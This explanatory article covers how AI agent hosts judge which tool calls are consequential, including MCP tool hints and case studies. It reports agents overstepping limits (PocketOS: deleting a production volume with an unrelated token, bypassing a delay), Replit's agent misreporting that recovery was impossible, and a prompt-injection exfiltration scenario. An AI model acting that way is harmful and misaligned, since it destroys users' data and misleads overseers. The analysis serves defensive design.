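# How AI agent systems decide which actions are consequential: reversibility, cost and external reach

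## What makes an agent's action consequential

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by using software tools. It can search files, run commands, edit documents, send messages and, in some products, spend money. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent can act on a bad idea within seconds. The software around it therefore has to sort its actions into those that can run at once, those that should wait for a person, and those that should not run at all. Most agent actions are trivial, such as listing the contents of a folder. A small share are consequential, which means they are hard to undo, costly if wrong, or able to affect people and systems outside the user's control. A request for a trivial action can look almost the same as a request for a consequential one.

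### Between the proposal and the execution

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient, subject and body of an email. The host, the application that runs the agent (such as a coding assistant or chat program), passes the call to the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call.

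Each action an agent takes begins as a written proposal, a call that the host can classify before it has any effect. The host can let the call through, block it, or show an approval prompt, which holds the call until a person allows or refuses it. This check is easiest when the call names its operation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that enforcing a policy is harder when the agent works through a graphical interface, where the proposal may be only a click at some point on the screen.

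A host application does not have to check a tool call before running it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. One of them, NextChat, logs the call and forwards it straight to the tool. Another, ChatMCP, requires the user to answer a dialog before anything runs. Only 37.2% of the applications have such a blocking step, while 90.8% keep some sort of log, which can help reconstruct a deletion but can't prevent it. These percentages count every application equally, regardless of how widely it is used.

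### Three questions about an action

Whether an action is consequential depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Undoing an action can mean restoring the earlier state exactly, or compensating with a further action that leaves some difference behind. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who cancels a booked ticket for a fee, which is compensation. Some actions allow neither, such as a payment that has settled or the deletion of unique data without a backup.

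Fewer actions are reversible than it seems. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state: someone recorded that state in full, the person the agent acts for already has the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A company that publishes its price list by mistake can take the page down, but a competitor who read it still has the prices. Restoring a perfect saved copy can also do damage, because putting back yesterday's version of a document erases whatever a colleague has added since.

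The cost of a wrong action, meaning the harm or loss it causes, is separate from its reversibility. An hour's outage of a hospital's booking system is reversible, since someone can switch the system back on, but it is still costly. Deleting an unwanted draft is permanent but harmless. Waghmare and Sufi keep severity out of their classification because an action that allows compensation may hurt people before the compensation arrives. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, likewise lists stakes and reversibility as separate reasons for monitoring an agent more closely, alongside the range of the agent's abilities. Part of the cost is the blast radius, meaning how much a wrong action affects, such as one row of a database or every row. A host can sometimes read this from the call, as with the sum in a payment, but the call usually doesn't show whether a database table holds test data or patients'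 records.

External reach is the degree to which an action's effects or data leave the user's own files, accounts and systems. It often depends more on a tool call's arguments than on the tool. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), which grades the harm in recorded agent runs, determines an email's reach from its recipients, because the same tool can write to the user alone or to a stranger. Reading can have external reach too. A web search that includes a client's name sends that name to the search company, even though it changes nothing on the user's computer.

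Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, suggests sample instructions that list destructive operations (deleting files, dropping database tables), hard-to-reverse operations (overwriting the shared history of a code project) and, separately, operations visible to others, such as pushing code or sending messages. A test based only on reversibility would miss the last group. For instance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classifies opening a pull request, a proposal to merge code that colleagues review, as a reversible internal action. The author can close the pull request, but colleagues may already have read it.

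### Whether the user asked for it

None of these questions determines whether the agent had permission. A user who tells an agent to delete a retired database has authorized a severe action. An agent can also take a minor action without authorization, which is easier to overlook. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which Emily asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. While making the list, the agent also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional messages. She loses nothing of value, but she had asked only for suggestions.

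Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents that overstepped, and ran them with four models in three agent frameworks. The sandbox, which limited what the agents could touch, deliberately left the forbidden action possible, because being able to delete a file is not the same as having permission to delete it. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% where overstepping did direct harm and 20.8% where it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. A check that looks only for harm would therefore miss much of the unauthorized behavior. The 19.2% figure is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use, because every task contains some pressure or temptation to do so.

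Permission also has several parts. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the objective it may pursue and the period in which it may act. An agent can stay within three of these limits and break the fourth, for example by continuing after the job has ended. A person's approval is not always enough either. For agents that handle payments, Anthropic's developer guide recommends an instruction never to release money, even when a person says they have approved it, and to leave the release to a person. Developers who want an agent to make payments can drop that rule, and the guide then advises them to have a person approve each one.

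### One command, three targets

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes the Unix command `rm -rf` followed by the name of a folder. This command deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving the files to a recycle bin. The folder might be `build/`, which holds files that a compiler generated from source code; `~`, the user's home directory; or a folder that a team shares over the network.

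| | Build files | Home directory | Shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | In effect yes: a new build makes equivalent files | Only as far as the last backup goes | Perhaps, if the server keeps old versions and an administrator helps |
| What does it cost if wrong? | Some minutes of computing | Documents, keys and settings, possibly years of them | The work of everyone who uses the folder |
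| Whom does it reach? | Nobody else | Nobody else directly | Every colleague with access |
| Did the user ask for it? | Very likely | No | Doubtful, even if the user's account can delete there |

The commands in the three columns differ only in their last word. Even that word is not enough to judge the possible harm, because someone may have saved handwritten notes in `build/`, or the agent may be working in the wrong project, where a folder of the same name holds something else. Such facts, which are not in the command, determine how bad a mistake is, as they did when an agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS.

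### Where a host can find the answers

There are four usual ways to get such facts. The author of a tool can declare them, as with the tool hints of the Model Context Protocol, but a delete tool's declaration is the same for all three folders. A host can check commands against a list of dangerous ones, but if `rm -rf` is on the list, the host stops all three deletions, including the harmless one. The host can also have a model judge the call in context, and some coding assistants now run a separate reviewer model that can weigh the command against the user's request. Finally, the host can preview the effects with a dry run, which reports what the operation would do without doing it. For a deletion, the preview is a list of files, which would include the notes in `build/` but wouldn't show whether a backup exists.

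A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it stops. The two rates have different denominators, so measuring both can reveal failures that overall accuracy hides when dangerous actions are rare. If one call in a hundred is dangerous, a check that never stops anything is right 99% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. A host that asks a person to approve every call has a false alarm rate of 100%, and its miss rate is zero only if the person reads every prompt carefully.

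### How rare irreversible actions are

The best-known estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on its Claude models, and had Claude label each one. Claude judged 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, irreversible. Of all the calls sampled, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

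Suppose, purely for illustration, that the irreversible calls are the dangerous ones, and that a check has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 calls, 80 are dangerous and the check stops 72 of them. It also stops 496 of the 9,920 harmless calls. In general, with a dangerous share $d$, a miss rate $m$ and a false alarm rate $f$, the share of stops that were warranted is

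$$\frac{d(1-m)}{d(1-m)+(1-d)f}$$

which comes to about one in eight. For half of the stops to be warranted, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7%. A check that sounds quite accurate can thus leave a person refusing almost nothing and approving nearly everything.

The 0.8% figure is limited to one provider and a few months from late 2025 to early 2026. Nearly half of the calls were software engineering, where actions are comparatively easy to undo. Claude labeled the calls, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% figure for human involvement as an upper bound. The sample also mixes real work with tests that only simulate it.

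The 0.8% share also depends on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as open to compensation, since the sender can follow it with a correction, so the share would presumably be lower under their scheme. The 0.8% leaves out reversible actions, even those that are expensive or public.

Anthropic also judged the calls in isolation, because it could not link them into sessions. Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of 100-call tasks would contain at least one such call. Real calls are not independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster in certain tasks, so the true figure is likely lower. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* raises a further problem,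 which is that a series of individually permissible calls can add up to an impermissible result that no per-call label can catch.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyze it; and action tools, which directly change something outside the model, such as by editing a file or steering a drone. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage over those 16 months.

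Stein measured "usage" by downloads of software packages, which could be matched to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers that supply the tools. Each download counted as one use of every tool in the package, whether or not an agent ever called it, so the 65% figure for action tools doesn't measure the share of calls that change things. Without weighting by downloads, action tools make up 36% of published tools. The trend is probably real, since downloads shifted heavily toward tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

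An action can change something without being consequential. Most file edits, for example, are easy to undo. Broad categories can also include actions that change nothing. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that calls that execute or write made up roughly 70% to 90% of the total late in many benchmark runs, but that count includes every shell command, even `ls`, which only lists files. Rising action-tool figures are therefore compatible with an irreversible share of 0.8%.

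Stein found that general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, which makes classification harder. The risk of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency is clear. With a browser tool, one click may open a menu and the next may place an order, so a label for the whole tool gives a host little information about the risk of any one click. Stein also found that the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

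Total use has kept growing since then. In a later report on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic writes that coding agents now leave traces in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025. Even if the irreversible share of calls stayed at 0.8%, the number of irreversible calls would rise as total use grew.

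## The PocketOS database deletion and similar cases

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database with one request. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

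### Nine seconds

The agent was the coding assistant Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before releasing them to production, the live system customers use.

During the job, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, where a login detail did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give Railway instructions. It found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web domains.

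The agent then used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to send Railway the token, the volume's identifier and the name of an operation, `volumeDelete`. Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held the production database, and PocketOS's backups disappeared with it. Crane said the whole thing took nine seconds. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

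### The date and the amount of data lost

News reports disagree on the date of the deletion. Crane's post on Saturday, 25 April 2026, puts it on the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, also dates it to 24 April. A Cybersecurity News article reproduced in the database gives "Friday, April 25", probably a mix-up with the date of Crane's post.

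They also disagree on how much data PocketOS lost. The figure of three months of reservations comes from Crane's post and was accurate when he wrote it. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, states that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

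PocketOS seems to have lost about two days of access and little or no data. Nobody has published a count of the restored records, but Crane's confirmation is somewhat credible because a day earlier Crane had been publicly furious with Railway and had contacted lawyers.

Railway could recover the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane could not use these without Railway's help, so the deletion was irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's definition, even though the data was recovered. That help was not certain, because another customer had lost a volume through the same API operation on 13 April, and a Railway employee told them in a support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week, and it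 is unclear whether a less visible customer would have got their data back.

### Where the judgment failed

The request could have failed, or done no lasting harm, at several points before it reached the disk.

The agent acted on the wrong environment. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume's identifier. This reply may well be right, but it is weak evidence because a language model wrote it after the fact, in answer to a question that implied it had done wrong, and it is not a log of what produced the call. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent working in staging came to have the identifier of a production volume. A read-only query about what the volume was attached to would probably have shown which environments used it, at no risk.

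The token could do far more than the domain operations it was meant for. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab points out that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS had an account-wide token, the broadest kind, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page did not make the difference obvious. These options limit where a token works, but Crane also complained about what it can do. Custom domains usually belong to the live system, so even a token confined to PocketOS's production environment could presumably have deleted the production volume. The job needed a token limited to domain operations.

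Railway's API also ran the deletion without any confirmation or delay. On Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects, the same deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it before then. Cooper described the API route as a legacy endpoint without the delay, but the forum thread shows that Railway staff knew of the difference and that the documentation warned of permanent deletion. Anyone classifying the deletion by reversibility would therefore need to know whether the request went through the dashboard or the API.

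The backups that should have made the deletion harmless depended on the volume they protected. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab gives a milder account, in which deletion through the API made the backups "look unavailable" on the dashboard. Either way, Crane could not use them. A host that checked only whether backups existed would have judged the deletion recoverable.

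Cursor, the host, could also have stopped the command before it left the developer's machine. Its documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. Crane doesn't mention an approval prompt or say whether Cursor had permission to run commands without asking, so it is unclear whether a check failed or was switched off. The deletion was also hard to detect from the program's name, since developers routinely use `curl` to fetch web pages. Tom's Hardware found no public response from Cursor or Anthropic that week.

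### What Railway changed

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API now take effect after 48 hours, as on the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays the deletion of the backups. Unlike teaching agents to be careful, the delay makes a deletion recoverable whether the request comes from a person, a script or a confused agent, so Railway's system doesn't have to tell them apart.

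Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. That would have stopped the deletion. A delay only helps if someone notices in time, though Crane did notice within minutes. But many customers' scripts delete volumes with nobody present, and requiring a code would break them. Abdelwahab notes that automated deployment systems rely on the API carrying out any authenticated request.

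The delay also covers only the deletion of volumes, so it does not help if an agent destroys a database another way, for example by emptying its tables. In July 2026 a Railway customer reported that Railway's own agent had wiped a production database (denseflux, 2026, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*). The cause is unclear. Railway's support bot replied that the company could not restore data after user-initiated actions, including those the agent takes for the user.

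### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from Replit deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with the agent on Replit's platform, which lets people create software by describing what they want. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr's published account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

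The PocketOS agent confused staging with production, but in Lemkin's case Replit's platform used one database for both the preview and the live version of the app, which Lemkin had not realized. Even an agent that was careful to work only in the preview would have been changing live data.

The deletion also turned out to be reversible. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback to an earlier state would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks, so it may simply have produced a plausible answer. Its much-quoted explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results may likewise be only a plausible answer. A host that relied on the agent's own assessment of reversibility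 would have been wrong in both cases, since Cursor's agent had treated a severe deletion as a minor repair and Replit's agent described a recoverable loss as final.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had begun over the weekend to separate development databases from production ones, according to The Stack (2025). According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, although it can usually read a copy. When the user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for approval. If the user removes the whole database, Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days afterward.

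This would have stopped the SaaStr deletion however the agent had interpreted its instructions, but it leaves one indirect route to live data. Changes that the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach production when the app is published. If the agent has renamed a column, Replit drops the old column's data unless the user confirms the rename, so the protection then depends on the user reading the confirmation question.

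### A comparison that erased 22 tables

The PocketOS request contained the word "delete", but a command's name can reveal much less about its effect. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* describes a case from 28 July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 was repairing the structure of the database behind a developer's personal project. The developer had given it access to the live database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure, and afterwards all 22 tables were gone. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

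The agent ran a comparison command, and one of the arguments it supplied caused the deletion. Will Madden explains how in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), on Prisma's blog. Older versions of Prisma work out what a database should look like by replaying the project's whole history of changes in a second, disposable database, called the shadow database. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, since it is supposed to contain nothing of value. The agent had given the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database.

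Prisma's documentation warned against using the same address for both. Prisma 8 compares two descriptions of the database without connecting to any database, so the comparison needs no address. Madden is promoting this version in the article but also acknowledges a flaw in Prisma's earlier design, and the explanation matches the incident record.

### A test folder full of links

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The story rests on that post, which has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* rightly adds "allegedly". The details are still specific enough to be useful.

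The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test folder containing 614 Windows junctions, links that look like ordinary folders, which pointed to the developer's live files. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed the junctions and deleted everything they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files, about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete.

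The loss included most of the project's Git repository, which stores the earlier versions that developers use to undo mistakes. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. As with PocketOS, the recovery copies were stored in the same place as the data. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticized the lack of a copy on another machine.

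*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a similar accident, also based on one person's report. The user had moved the computer's standard folders, such as Downloads, to a second drive, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex wiped about 240 gigabytes there, outside the project it was working on.

### Which checks would have worked

The table applies the same four checks to each case. The verdicts are inferences from the published accounts, because nobody has rerun the incidents with the checks in place.

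| | PocketOS | SaaStr | Prisma project | Linked test folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to the agent | In place, and failed | In place, and failed | None reported | In place, and failed |
| Approval prompt showing the command | Perhaps: it names a deletion, but not the environment | Probably: Lemkin wanted no changes at all | Unlikely: it looks like a comparison | Unlikely: the deletion was in the test folder |
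| Access limited to test systems | Yes | Yes, but Replit had no separate test database | Yes | Yes, if the operating system had blocked changes to the live files |
| Way back outside the agent's reach | Yes, within 48 hours under Railway's new rule | Yes, this is how Lemkin got the data back | A recent backup would have limited the loss | A copy on another machine would have limited the loss |

Approval prompts are least effective when a destructive command looks harmless. In the Prisma case, a person would have had to recognize a database address inside a long command and know what Prisma does with a shadow database. In the linked-folder case, the person would have seen a request to clear a test folder, which is what they had asked for. A preview of the affected files would have been more useful there, because a list of 55,550 files would have looked suspicious for a job that called for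 7,300.

Limiting access works in every column and does not depend on anyone understanding the command, but it is the least convenient of the four. The Prisma developer had deliberately connected the agent to the live database, and Madden admits that many people do this on small projects because it is easier.

### Why the written rules did not hold

PocketOS had written safety rules into its project settings, and Cursor adds its own rules to the text that its model receives. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". This is accurate because the host only adds the rules to the text that the model reads before it writes a call. Unless the host has a separate check, nothing compares that call with the rules before the tool runs, so the rules change how likely a bad call is but can't make it impossible.

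A rule also has to cover the case at hand, and the model has to recognize that it does. One rule that the PocketOS agent quoted back to Crane forbids destructive *git* commands, such as overwriting a project's shared history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume through a web request is not a git command. The agent reasonably extended the rule to volumes, but only after Crane had asked about the deletion. Another rule was never to guess, which a model can follow only when it recognizes that it is guessing. If it treats "this volume belongs to staging" as a fact, it won't apply the rule.

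In the linked test folder case, the agent may not have disregarded its instruction to leave the original files alone. It seems to have believed it was deleting copies. More emphatic wording would not have helped, because the agent was mistaken about what the folders were.

Instructions can also conflict with what the tools print. Madden points out that when a database tool blocks a risky operation in an automated run, the error message often names the option that overrides the block, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`, which an agent trying to make the command succeed can then use. Madden attributes another incident to this, in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables because the project's settings file pointed to production. Some of Prisma's error messages used to suggest a command that wipes the database.

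The SaaStr freeze was an instruction that could easily be mistaken for a control. SaaStr writes that enforcing a freeze was impossible on Replit's platform. The freeze existed only as messages in a conversation, repeated eleven times. Fortune nevertheless described it as a protective measure meant to prevent changes to production systems.

These incidents show that a written rule can fail without any warning, which is tolerable when an agent is editing a file and much less so when it is deleting a company's records. They don't show that written rules are useless, or how often rules work. Incident reports are a biased sample, because people rarely report the times an agent read a rule and stopped.

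Enforced checks can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 bug in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. When a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. Cursor's staff acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits.

A check also protects only against requests that pass through it. The PocketOS agent found a token in a file and sent its request straight to Railway's API, bypassing the dashboard's delay and every other protection Railway had built. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's server for AI agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue" there. That may be true of an agent that uses the server, but the PocketOS agent didn't. Madden similarly writes of Prisma 8 that no tool can stop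 a program that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection to the database. Prisma therefore plans a service that runs changes on the database itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs those credentials.

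## Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Prisma command's name didn't show that it could wipe a database, but the person who writes a tool usually knows whether it can do that kind of damage. The Model Context Protocol lets the tool's author attach short labels to it, such as read-only or destructive, and a host can use them to decide whether to ask the user before running a call. These labels are called tool hints, or annotations in the specification.

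### How a tool reaches an agent

The protocol connects hosts to servers, which are programs that offer tools. A calendar company, for instance, might publish a server with one tool that lists events and another that creates them. Anyone can write a server, and a user can connect one host to servers from many authors.

The host first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description, its arguments and any hints from its author. When the model writes a tool call, the host forwards it as a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the tool's code. The model has no access to that code, so it has to rely on the description.

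The Model Context Protocol specification marks requirements with "must" and recommendations with "should". Under *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on tools, a person should always be able to refuse a call, and hosts should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, so a host that never asks can still conform. Hosts must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### Four hints and their defaults

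The revision of 26 March 2025 added the hints to the protocol, and there are still only four that describe a tool's behavior. The table combines the definitions in *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of the protocol's reference for programmers, with uses that Ola Hungerford, Sam Morrow and Luca Chang suggested in a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the author omits it | What a host can do when it is true |
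|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something; false means it only adds | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, such as websites | True | Treat the output as possibly hostile |

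The default hint values are the most cautious ones, so a host that follows them treats an unlabeled tool that tells the time the same way as an unlabeled tool that drops a database. When the developer of a harmless tool omits the hints, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, which is better than losing a database.

The idempotent hint matters mostly when a connection breaks and the host has to decide whether to retry. If a payment request times out, the host can't determine whether the payment went through, and a second attempt might pay twice. A request to set a thermostat to 20 degrees can be repeated safely because the second request has no further effect.

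Three sample tools illustrate the definitions. The first fetches a web page, the second deletes one of the user's notes, and the third sends an email.

| | `fetch_page` | `delete_note` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | True | False | False |
| Destructive | Not relevant | True | False |
| Idempotent | Not relevant | True | False |
| Open world | True | False | True |

Deleting the same note twice has no more effect than deleting it once, so `delete_note` is idempotent, although the deletion may be permanent. Sending an email adds a message to someone's inbox and destroys nothing, so a tool's author can accurately mark `send_email` as non-destructive. A host that skips the confirmation prompt for non-destructive tools would then let an agent email a stranger without asking the user. Only the open-world hint distinguishes `send_email` from a tool that adds a line to the user's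 own diary.

None of the four hints covers reversibility or cost. A tool that moves a file to the recycle bin and one that wipes a disk could both carry `destructiveHint: true`, because a yes-or-no value can't express the difference. A five-level scale of reversibility can, and so can the impact ratings in PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line shell. The meaning of the open-world hint also depends on where the server runs. Hungerford and colleagues note that "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine or anything outside a company's network.

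### The dispute over hints that a host cannot trust

A server's author writes the hints and may be careless or malicious, so a tool declared read-only can still delete files when the agent calls it. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable." Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

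The argument for keeping hints is that many servers are not hostile. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, and can use them to enforce a rule such as "no destructive tools without approval". As a compromise, the protocol defines every annotation as a hint, requires hosts to distrust hints by default, and lets each host decide how much weight to give them.

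A hint needs more trust when it would remove a confirmation prompt than when it would add one. The host can safely believe an unknown server that labels a tool destructive, because the worst outcome is an unnecessary prompt. Believing that server when it labels a tool read-only removes a prompt, which is what an attacker would want. As Hungerford and colleagues put it, a read-only hint from an untrusted server isn't actionable.

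Few hosts make this distinction. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most trust any server the user has installed. They also found no host that showed hints in its approval prompts. The closest thing to a widely used application of hints was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had switched on. They report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want many more hints than exist.

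Hints don't enforce anything, even when they are accurate. Hungerford and colleagues recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out. Hints also cover only calls that go through the protocol, and the PocketOS agent's `curl` request did not.

### One label for every argument

A hint applies to a whole tool, but the danger often depends on the arguments. In *SEP-1862*, Morrow, a GitHub employee posting as SamMorrowDrums (2025), describes a tool called `manage_files` that can read, write or delete, depending on an argument. Because it can delete, its author must label it destructive. A host that honors the label then interrupts the user even when the agent is only reading, and Morrow adds that models may avoid a tool with such a label. Splitting it into three tools would solve this problem, but the delete tool would still have the same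 hint whether its target was `build/` or a home directory.

To address this, Morrow proposes a preliminary request, `tools/resolve`. Before calling a tool, the host sends the server the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server returns the tool's definition with hints adjusted to them. For `manage_files` with the argument "read", the hints would mark the call as read-only and non-destructive. Hosts that skip this step would still use the fixed hints, which describe the worst case. The server has to answer within milliseconds, which probably rules out thoroughly checking what a deletion would affect. The adjusted hints come from the same server as the fixed ones, so the problem of trust remains.

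Other proposals would add new labels. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, after running into gaps while using the protocol in their products. Experimental code for it by kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, lets a server declare how sensitive its data is, where the data goes and how severe the outcome could be. These labels would cover cost and external reach much better than the existing four.

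None of these proposals has reached the protocol. An interest group formed to consider them together, but it can only make recommendations. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, listed four of the proposals as drafts, including Morrow's. The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, made large changes elsewhere, but the project's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the four hints. In late November 2026, the project's index of accepted and final proposals contained none of the proposals for richer or adjustable hints.

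One reason may be that the project's priorities lay elsewhere. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists the previous roadmap's four priorities as scalability, communication between agents, governance and readiness for large companies. Hungerford and colleagues also set a demanding test for any new hint, asking what a host would do differently because of it. They think a label that is useful only when true should be a rule enforced in the authorization system or the runtime, not a hint.

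### Risk from combining tools

Even when every tool's hints are correct, they can still miss a danger that arises from using the tools together. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three abilities that lets an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider wrote, and a way to send information out. The attack, known as prompt injection, works because language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's.

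Suppose an agent has two tools that are accurately labeled read-only, `read_note` and the `fetch_page` tool from the table. It opens a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to read the user's notes and then fetch a URL on the attacker's site with the text of the notes added to the end of the URL. The agent obeys, and because each call only reads, a host that skips prompts for read-only tools never asks the user for approval. The attacker can then read the notes in the web server's log.

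Hungerford and colleagues describe a demonstration that used a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's computer. They conclude that the risk depends on the whole session, meaning everything the agent can use and has read during a piece of work, because users routinely combine servers from different authors. Whether a tool that searches email is safe, for example, depends on what else the agent can do.

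One defense is for the host to mark the session as tainted once the agent has read outside content, then ask for approval before any call that could send data out. The host has to know which tools read private data, which return outsiders' content and which can send data out. The four hints don't provide this information, because the open-world hint covers both reading from outsiders and sending to them, and no hint marks private data. Several of the open proposals, including SEP-1913, would add the missing labels.

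The host has to do this tracking, because a server receives only the calls addressed to it. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so the protocol no longer links even those calls to one another.

### How many tools carry hints

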